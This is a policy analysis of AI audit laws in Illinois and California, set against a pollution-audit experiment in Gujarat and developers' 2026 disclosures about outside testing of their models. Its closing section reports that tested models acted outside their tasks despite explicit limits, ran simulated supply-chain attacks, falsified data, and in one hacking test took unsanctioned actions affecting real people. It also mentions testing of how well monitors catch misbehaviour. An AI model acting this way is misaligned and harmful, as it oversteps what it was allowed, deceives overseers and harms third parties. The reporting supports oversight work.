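The company has to give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, which would make it hard for the auditor to defend a finding that the company disputes. "Materials" doesn't obviously include the model itself, and the Act gives the auditor no express right to interview staff, so an auditor checking whether a hacking test was done properly may have to rely on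 logs and internal reports.

Still, this is better access to a company's reasoning than California or New York guarantees any outsider. The auditor has to check whether the company assessed a risk the way it promised in its framework, so it can make a strong case for seeing the assessment. That includes assessments of models used only inside the company, which the public never sees.

The auditor's main finding is whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must also:

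- describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance;
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- name the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have;
- explain the method and what kind of information the auditor reviewed.

The lead auditor signs it. The words "substantially" and "material" allow for some shortfall, so a company that ran 38 of the 40 hacking tests it had promised would probably pass.

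The report goes to the company first. Within 30 days, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the agency that administers the Act. The redaction rules match California's.

The state may see no more of the report than the public does. Officials can ask for access, but the company can make the same redactions, so they gain little beyond the copy they already have. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the full text in a lawsuit. The Act exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from public records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to have some. But an auditor that finds something alarming has no duty to tell the state, and the company being audited decides first what to redact.

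### What the auditor has to judge

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections.

| What an auditor could ask | Does the audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Does the framework address all ten subjects? | Yes |
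| Did the company follow its framework? | Yes |
| Is the framework good enough to control the risk? | No, with a small opening in the duty to update it |
| Did the company carry out the risk assessments it promised? | Yes |
| Do those assessments support their conclusions? | Only indirectly, through the ban on misleading statements |
| Did the company report safety incidents to the state on time? | Not directly |

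The law firms that have written about the Act read it similarly. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes an audit that shows whether a company's processes operate as intended. Akerman emphasises that the auditor checks whether a company followed its own stated protocols, not whether its models are good or bad.

The company decides what those protocols are. If it sets the threshold for dangerous hacking ability far too high, the auditor checks whether the company applied that threshold. The company must review its framework every year and update it "as appropriate", so an auditor could perhaps object to a badly outdated one. But the auditor's recommendations are supposed to be about improving compliance, not the framework.

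Vague frameworks are also a problem because Illinois doesn't require auditors to identify parts that are too unclear to check, as the audit that California considered in 2025 would have done. A promise to use external experts "where appropriate" will therefore be very easy to keep, though an auditor could mention the vagueness when it assesses internal controls.

Section 10(f), the ban on misleading statements, gives the auditor a way to examine a company's risk estimate. It has the same wording as California's ban, including the defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company publishes its view that a major attack is "unlikely", an auditor checking compliance with 10(f) may have to judge whether that statement was reasonable. This is close to an outside reviewer's job, but the company would only have to avoid misleading statements, which is much easier than showing that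 its conclusion follows from the evidence.

Section 17 offers some support for a broader reading. It lets a company comply with a designated federal rule instead of the Act if that rule requires audits of the company's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own. This wording suggests that the drafters thought the Illinois audit covered risk assessments too. However, an audit "of" an assessment could just mean checking that the company did the assessment as promised, and section 10(d), which creates the audit, mentions only compliance. A cautious auditor will probably follow section 10(d).

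The compliance audit could still expose some abuses that would probably go undetected under California's law. For example, if a company's "outside evaluator" was a consultant who had access for only one afternoon, an Illinois auditor can ask for the contract and the access records, and report that the company's statement was misleading.

### How a poor estimate can pass

In the hospital example, the company might promise in its framework to test every new model on 40 practice networks, have a panel of senior staff estimate the risk of a major attack, and release the model only if the panel rates that risk "unlikely" and the head of safety agrees.

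In the company's tests, the model breaks into 12 networks. The panel assumes that only five criminal gangs would try to use the model and relies on a filter to stop them. The figure of five comes from an old report, and outside testers have already got past the filter in two days. The panel knows this but thinks few gangs would be so persistent. It rates the risk as "unlikely", the head of safety signs, and the company releases the model.

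The auditor finds records of all 40 tests, minutes of the panel's meeting and the signature. The company did everything its framework promised, so it has substantially complied. The auditor may think five gangs is far too low, but the framework did not require a current figure. The auditor could question the published word "unlikely" under 10(f), but the company has a decent defence because the panel considered the evidence and seems to have believed its answer.

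The audit gives companies another reason to promise less in their frameworks. If this company had written a more careful framework, promising to use current crime data and to redo its estimate whenever testers got past a safeguard, the auditor would have found two material deviations.

### The rewrite in May

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first version of the audit clause on 11 May 2026, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). It would have applied from 2027 and closely resembled the clause New York had dropped. It required the auditor to be "independent" but set no further rules on independence and required no particular competence. But the auditor would have had to report any violation it identified, however small, and officials could have asked for the report with only the redactions federal law required.

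Eight days later, Edly-Allen filed a second amendment with the audit wording that became law. It delayed the start to 2028, added the rules on competence and financial interests, and allowed companies to restrict note-taking and copying. It also limited the findings to "material deviations" and allowed more redactions in the state's copy. Like the earlier version, it did not require the auditor to judge the risk. The changes made companies more likely to hire a credible auditor but reduced the chance that the state would learn everything the auditor found.

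The Senate passed the bill on 21 May and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. MeriTalk reports votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate.

### Who supported it

Edly-Allen said the law would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that some harm had already happened. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports his examples, a mass shooting inspired by AI and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI systems. He compared AI to cars and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning. Pritzker told reporters that Congress should have acted but that many of its members were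 "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI wants similar state laws to add up to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Law firms disagree about how close the states have come. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Only Illinois requires outside audits, but its rule will probably reach all the leading developers because they operate nationwide.

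Companies also had less reason to fear this audit than a stricter one, because they write the framework, pick the auditor and redact the report, and the auditor cannot block a release.

### Are there enough auditors?

The main opponents were technology trade groups. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* names NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, also objected to the audit.

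Bos (2026) argued in NetChoice's 26 May testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or face penalties of up to $3 million. Auditors of frontier AI safety had no certification, licensing or agreed method, and the bill didn't assign anyone to create them. CCIA made the same case to Pritzker on 5 June in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), warning of "process for process's sake". CCIA wanted Illinois to follow Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent verification was feasible before requiring any.

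Some of NetChoice's testimony doesn't match the law Pritzker signed. Bos criticised a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, neither of which is in the Act. Bos may have used an older text, since Didech's earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covered child protection. Bos also warned that compliance costs would fall hardest on startups, but the audit applies only to companies whose group had revenue above $500 million.

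The complaint about missing auditors is more serious. James and Chase Malackowski, who don't write for a trade group, made it too. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), they wrote that the Act requires an audit and describes a profession that doesn't exist.

Supporters of the requirement, including NYU Stern, reject this objection. NYU Stern calls it weak, partly because the 2028 start gives auditors time to prepare. Supporters also point out that large audit firms already exist. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, said people broadly expected AI companies to be able to use the Big Four accounting firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

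The audit's narrow scope also strengthens the supporters' case. Accountants routinely check whether a client followed a written procedure and whether its internal controls work, and they have general standards for doing so. They can find out whether a panel met before a release without an agreed science of AI risk, though they would need one to judge whether the panel was right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

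Most companies will probably find an auditor by 2028. A likelier failure is the one CCIA warned about, in which a large accounting firm brings in two or three specialists and produces a tidy report on paperwork. Even checking compliance can take expertise. If a company promises in its framework that testers will try hard to draw out a model's hacking ability, only someone who has done such testing can tell from the logs whether they did.

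CCIA was also right that Illinois left the standards to others. The first auditors and their clients will largely decide what a normal audit looks like, and a company that finds its audit too demanding can hire a different firm the next year. The EU Code makes an exception for companies that can't find qualified evaluators, but the Act has no such exception for auditors. The Attorney General could still choose not to sue, or could seek a small penalty, since the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

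Other critics oppose the law more broadly, saying that it holds back innovation and favours some companies over others (Reed 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, is friendlier to the approach the three states share. Its comparison of their laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois audit is compatible with that view because it sets no safety standard of its own and checks what companies already have to write down.

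### Before the first audit

No company has had to commission an audit yet, and the state agency doesn't appear to have issued any guidance on audits. It may not issue much, because the Act requires it to collect incident reports, register large developers and charge them for the cost of running the system, but not to approve auditors or define the standards they must follow. Approval and standards may come from elsewhere. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that Virginia's legislature could consider licensing auditors in early 2027, and California passed its own laws on approving and registering them this year.

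Companies could eventually choose to follow a federal rule in place of the Illinois audit requirement, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. Edly-Allen's first draft didn't include that condition. Congress could override the Act altogether, and President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws gives companies some reason to wait before spending much on preparations.

An audit early in 2028 would also cover only a few weeks of compliance, because a company's duty to follow its framework under Illinois law begins on the same day as its duty to hire an auditor. The Act sets a deadline for publishing the audit report once the company has it, but not for finishing the audit, so a company that hires its auditor in December 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029. The agency could therefore have few audits to draw on for its first yearly report to the legislature, due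 by 1 January 2029.

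## California's 2026 laws on approving and registering auditors

Illinois requires an outside audit but has no system for approving auditors. California now has such a system, but the two laws Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 to regulate people who assess AI do not require developers to hire them. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

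SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Both laws use the term "covered AI audit" for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) quotes Newsom linking the laws to concerns raised by "recent incidents".

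| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency does | Designates IVOs | Registers AI auditors |
| Deadline for the agency | Criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| Test for entry | Expertise, technical staff, independence, handling of conflicts of interest | None beyond supplying information and paying a fee |
| Payment by the developer | Allowed at market rates, but never tied to the result | Allowed if reasonable |
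| Former employees of the developer | No specific rule | Can't audit work they had a material part in during the previous 12 months |
| Sanction | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| Must a developer use one? | No | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors can carry out covered audits |

### How SB 813 selects organisations

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, designation criteria and procedures for suspending IVOs. The law sets no date for the first designation, so there may be no IVOs before 2028.

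Applicants must explain their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must at least consider whether they can assess the risks of an AI system, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess. The word "consider" gives the agency some discretion over how strict to be.

SB 813's independence test closely follows the wording of the EU Code, except that it rules out only operational and management dependence on the company, not financial dependence. It separately requires that financial relationships don't affect the IVO's judgement. An organisation that gets most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the Code's test, but might qualify in California if it could show that it managed the conflict of interest well.

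In its suspension procedures, the agency must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. SB 813 sets no fines.

It is less clear what an IVO should judge. By definition, an IVO is an AI auditor, meaning somebody who carries out covered audits. But it earns its designation through expertise in assessing risk, and under another clause it can register without auditing compliance with state law. In the hospital example, an IVO could run the 40 practice networks, check that the company ran them, or judge whether 12 break-ins support the word "unlikely". The developer and the IVO would settle this in their contract, along with how much access the IVO gets. The criteria also refer to an AI system or model "in operation", so the agency may need to clarify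 whether they cover work on unreleased models.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods, and any changes to its application or to governance policies and funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to include the IVO's findings about any company.

The agency must also convene working groups on standards and criteria, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies know the technology best, but their membership also gives them a say in the rules for their own assessors.

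### What a developer gains

The only legal benefit is in lawsuits over harm caused by AI. If an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter", a court must treat that fact as relevant but not conclusive.

If a hospital sued the developer after an attack, the developer could cite the audit as evidence that it took care, and the hospital could try to obtain the audit report and show that the developer ignored a warning in it. A court would probably have considered the audit relevant even without the clause, so the clause adds little. The clause also depends on the agency identifying standards for audits, but the law's list of tasks due by 2028 mostly concerns criteria for auditors. The clause wouldn't help a developer sued by the Attorney General for breaking its own framework, unless the suit also alleged that the model caused harm.

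Early versions of the bill offered developers much more. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to rebut that presumption. This would have given companies strong reasons both to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier.

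A later version replaced these bodies with IVOs and gave the main role to a state commission. A California State Assembly analysis describes two sets of standards that the commission would have written, one for compliance with California law and another for systems that substantially exceeded it. The final law omits both the commission and the two sets of standards. Without the presumption, a careless company has less to gain from a lenient assessor, but a careful company also has less reason to pay for an assessment.

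### How the AB 1405 registry works

Under AB 1405, the state registers auditors without approving them. The law requires no exam or minimum experience, and the registry must display a prominent notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors listed.

Auditors must list the California laws they audit under and any certifications they hold. They must also provide a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards they use and gives the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency publishes all this, though auditors can redact trade secrets. Companies choosing an auditor could use this information to compare methods, as could journalists looking into why a developer chose a particular auditor.

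The rules for registered auditors are stricter than the entry requirements. An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it can't audit its own work. For example, a consultancy that designed a developer's procedure for estimating the risk of a hospital attack couldn't audit that procedure. An audit team must collectively have the necessary skills and must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few such standards may exist for frontier AI by 2029.

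Individual auditors cannot negotiate for a job with the developer while they are working on the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law has no such period, so they can seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms have to register, but they can follow their profession's own rules instead of AB 1405's rules on independence and most of its rules on reports. This avoids duplication, since accountants already have detailed rules on independence. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. So if developers mostly hire the big accounting firms, a board set up to regulate accountants will handle complaints about AI audits.

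The auditor's report must describe the results, any deficiencies and suitable remedies, and whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, as far as the audit covers them. It must also describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The auditor delivers the report only to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep it for at least 10 years.

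Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency. AB 1405 also protects the auditor's employees if they report that the auditor is breaking the law's rules. It doesn't protect them if they warn the state that a developer's model is dangerous.

An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. From 2029, an auditor without registration can't sell covered audits in California. The law sets no fines, and it has no specific penalty for an auditor that never registers.

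### Little connection to SB 53

Neither law amends SB 53, and only the official summaries printed with the two laws mention it. Any connection depends on the definition of a covered AI audit. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an outsider who checks whether a developer did so is probably assessing controls that the developer needs to comply with state law, and would have to register from 2029. An earlier version of AB 1405 wouldn't have required this. According to a California Legislature analysis, that version covered only audits required by state statute, and SB 53 doesn't require any.

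External evaluators mostly seem to fall outside the definition. A team that counts how many of 40 networks a model breaks into is testing the model, not the company's controls. A team that tries to get past the developer's filter is harder to classify, because a developer that promised the filter in its framework arguably needs it to comply with SB 53. An outside reviewer who assesses a developer's use of the word "unlikely" to describe a risk probably doesn't have to register, unless the review also covers whether the developer followed its procedure for estimating risk.

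The new laws don't clarify SB 53's vague provisions on third parties, and a developer doesn't have to disclose whether its evaluator is registered or designated. A developer could promise in its framework to use only designated IVOs, but the new laws give it little reason to.

The laws may matter more as preparation for a future audit requirement. When legislators considered adding audits to SB 53 in 2025, they accepted that there were few qualified auditors. By 2029, California should have a list of auditors, rules for their conduct and perhaps several IVOs. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the bills, describes the two laws as a framework in which IVOs can begin to operate.

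### Does it matter who picks and pays the assessor?

Both laws let the developer choose and pay its assessor. The question of who audits the auditors also arises under the White House's AI accord, which involves independent assessments. Desai (2026) asks it in *Schellman CEO* and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord, though Desai's own firm sells AI assurance.

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with the state's environmental regulator.

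Since 1996, industrial plants with high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that auditors made up some of the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

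The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. 3ie, which helped fund the study, puts the number of plants in the new system at 233. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
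- Independent technical agencies repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these repeat measurements showed that their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

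Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems and still found the improvement, so it doesn't seem to have come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

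The researchers tested all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would achieve alone. They have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest applies to AI evaluators. Gujarat's auditors were already certified and could be decertified, much as California's will be registered and could be removed, and neither measure kept the auditors honest. An AI evaluator may face a similar temptation when a model is near a threshold. If a developer's framework requires it to hold back any model that breaks into 15 of 40 networks, an evaluator who wants more work has a reason not to look hard for a fifteenth break-in.

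However, outright fabrication is probably less common in AI evaluations than in pollution reports. A fake pollution report was one of hundreds that the regulator hardly read, while researchers and journalists closely examine evaluations of leading models. An AI evaluator is more likely to run fewer tests or soften a finding, which is harder to detect and measure.

The small number of companies makes it harder to copy the Gujarat design. If six developers were each audited once a year, a 20% chance of a repeat check would produce about one check a year on average, and none in roughly one year out of four. The regulator could check all six, but it would need more qualified people. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the problems facing the assurance market. If only three firms can do the work and two have ties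 to the developer, only one independent firm is left, so assigning auditors at random would make little difference.

Repeat checks also work better for some tasks than others. Two teams can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the results with a legal limit. Similarly, a second team could rerun the hacking tests on the same version of a model, or check an auditor's records. But if two reviewers disagree about whether an attack on a hospital is "unlikely", they can't settle it with a measurement.

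Gujarat's plants probably polluted less because they expected the regulator to get better information. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes only to the company, so the state might never learn of serious problems that an honest auditor finds. Independent selection of auditors would therefore do less good unless the law also changed who receives the report.

### The case for letting developers choose

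Developers argue that outside assessors often supply expertise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes one of their functions as supplementation, which means designing tests in a specialised field or adding staff during busy periods. A company that needs a virologist for six weeks is better placed than a state agency to judge which one to hire. Choosing its own assessor also saves time when a release is near, and lets the company avoid giving an unreleased model to a firm with poor security or close ties to a competitor.

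These are good reasons for letting a company choose its advisers and many of its evaluators. They are weaker when the assessor's job is to check the company, because the company benefits from choosing an assessor who won't find much. A regulator could still address the practical concerns by approving a list of secure and competent firms and letting the company reject one for a stated conflict of interest.

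The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further by proposing a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide funding. It objects that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. This is somewhat overstated, because government institutes also test models, but it fairly describes most paid work. Central funding would resemble the pool in Gujarat.

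Evaluators have proposed their own rules, under which developers would still choose who evaluates them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside a company. It calls for evaluators that are not owned or governed by the developer, have no other significant business with it, and never accept pay that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them share where their conclusions differ. This could work a little like the repeat checks in Gujarat, since comparing reports would make an evaluator's leniency easier to spot.

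In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in the forum's separate independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators. AB 1405 fills some of the employment gaps for covered audits but doesn't address access. Paying evaluators from a central pool wouldn't solve the access problem either.

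Some evaluators depend on that access more than others. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an assessor at Redwood, a research organisation, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's survival. The loss would be more serious for an organisation whose main business is testing unreleased models. A legal right of access would help such organisations more than another conflict-of-interest policy would.

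Publishing assessments can also limit the harm from a developer's choice of assessor. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have clear ways to escalate concerns. Other experts could then criticise a weak assessment, but they would see only what the evaluator was free to publish.

### What effective assessment would require

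The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that independence alone isn't enough. A badly designed system could overlook the most consequential ways harm occurs, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people.

SB 813 does reasonably well on the last point, since the Legislature removed the presumption that would have protected certified developers in court. Its definition of AI also covers both everyday systems and frontier models, so IVOs could look at common harms as well as catastrophes. But an IVO that carries out only covered audits might never examine the assumption that just five gangs would try to use the model.

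New York City's experience suggests this could be a serious weakness. In 2021, the city passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. California's covered audits could have the same problem even if the state picked and paid every auditor.

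## What developers have disclosed about outside testing

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies pledged to "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks of their models. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report on their outside evaluators.

Breaking the pledge carried no penalty, and some companies did little to keep it. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google would not say whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to American or British government evaluators. Later that year, British lawmakers complained that Google's "minimal" model card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). *Evaluating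 AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August.

A large developer that did this today would break California's law, because its transparency report is due by the day of release. The law does much less to ensure the report is informative.

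### Who tested the 2026 models

Anthropic and OpenAI both used government and private testers in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government tester that appears most often.

| Model | Outside tester | What the tests covered | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | METR, Epoch AI | AI research ability | Before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | AISI | Hacking challenges, simulated multi-step attacks | AISI published its results |
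| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | METR | Automated AI research | Anthropic reported that METR's results fitted its own conclusion |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | AISI | Hacking | Cyber safeguards off, internet access on; AISI published its findings |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | METR | Automated AI research | Anthropic refused AISI access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | AISI | Actions beyond the scope of a task | AISI published other results on Astra in December |
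| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Apollo Research | Falsifying data | Compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | METR | Capabilities | Has its own section in Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | AISI | How easily monitors can catch the model misbehaving | Before release, safeguards off; AISI published its results |

METR's tests concern whether a model could do the work of AI researchers, which matters for loss of control because such a model could speed up the development of its successors. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes tests by METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation. On one machine learning task, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The task was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

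Anthropic reported that METR's testing of Mythos 5 "was consistent with" its conclusion that the model remained well below the company's own engineers in automated AI research. It reported much the same about Mythos 5.1. Readers can tell from these statements that METR didn't contradict the company, but not how thorough METR's testing was.

METR's work on Mythos 5.2 gets more space. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model on 9 November under two names, Fable for the version with strong cyber and biology safeguards and Mythos for the one that approved organisations can use. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card has separate sections on METR's and AISI's tests. A few days earlier, METR had published its own estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz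 cites this estimate when disputing one of Anthropic's conclusions about the model, which would have been harder if only Anthropic had described METR's work.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* says that outside tests of the model add "texture rather than reassurance". It reports that AISI found Astra sometimes acted outside its task even when the limits were explicit. In a minority of cases, it even carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol.

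None of the tests in the table covers biological weapons or large-scale manipulation, both of which are on the EU Code's list of risks. The companies may have used other evaluators to test for these risks, and the AI Office would learn about those evaluators from the Model Reports.

It can also be hard to tell who counts as an evaluator. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 describes a biology exercise with 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of them thought they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Participants recruited from outside a company supply evidence about its model, but the company still interprets the results. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether a developer could count such participants as "third-party evaluators".

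### What government testers can and can't do

AISI is part of a government department and doesn't depend on developers for its income. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also publishes findings under its own name. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Customers and journalists can compare these findings with the developer's system card.

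AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners, apparently the same body under a new name. AISI also says it doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers.

Private testers may have less control over what they publish. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public report because METR had seen sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and noted that no other report on its website had needed such approval. The arrangement may have given METR more information, but readers can't know what OpenAI asked it to change.

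Government testers still need the developer's permission. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had turned down pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 by AISI. Sources told the Financial Times that this worried people in the British government and at AISI. Two months later, AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release.

Anthropic's refusal didn't necessarily breach any of the rules. The EU Code lets a signatory choose its evaluators, and SB 53 has no provision on evaluators that a company turned away. A card that named METR and left out AISI could therefore be accurate and complete under the law, although the omission might matter more to a reader than knowing that METR was involved.

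Access before release doesn't guarantee a test of the product that customers get. OpenAI reported that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. Saying that "AISI tested the safeguards" would be true but misleading. In the hospital example, it would be as if an evaluator got past the hacking filter and the company repaired it, but the evaluator never got a proper chance to test the repaired filter.

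Outside testers can also lack the capacity to run some tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during a hacking test in July 2026. It resumed most of them at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI published the cards for Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September, so AISI may have been unable to do its most demanding cyber work on either model before release.

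AISI doesn't always say whose model it tested. Its December results include a model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI has not disclosed. The results may help other researchers, but nobody can use them to check a particular company's card.

### How much detail is enough?

The most useful disclosure about an outside test in 2026 was Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. It describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards used in Fable were off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI published its own investigation alongside Anthropic's.

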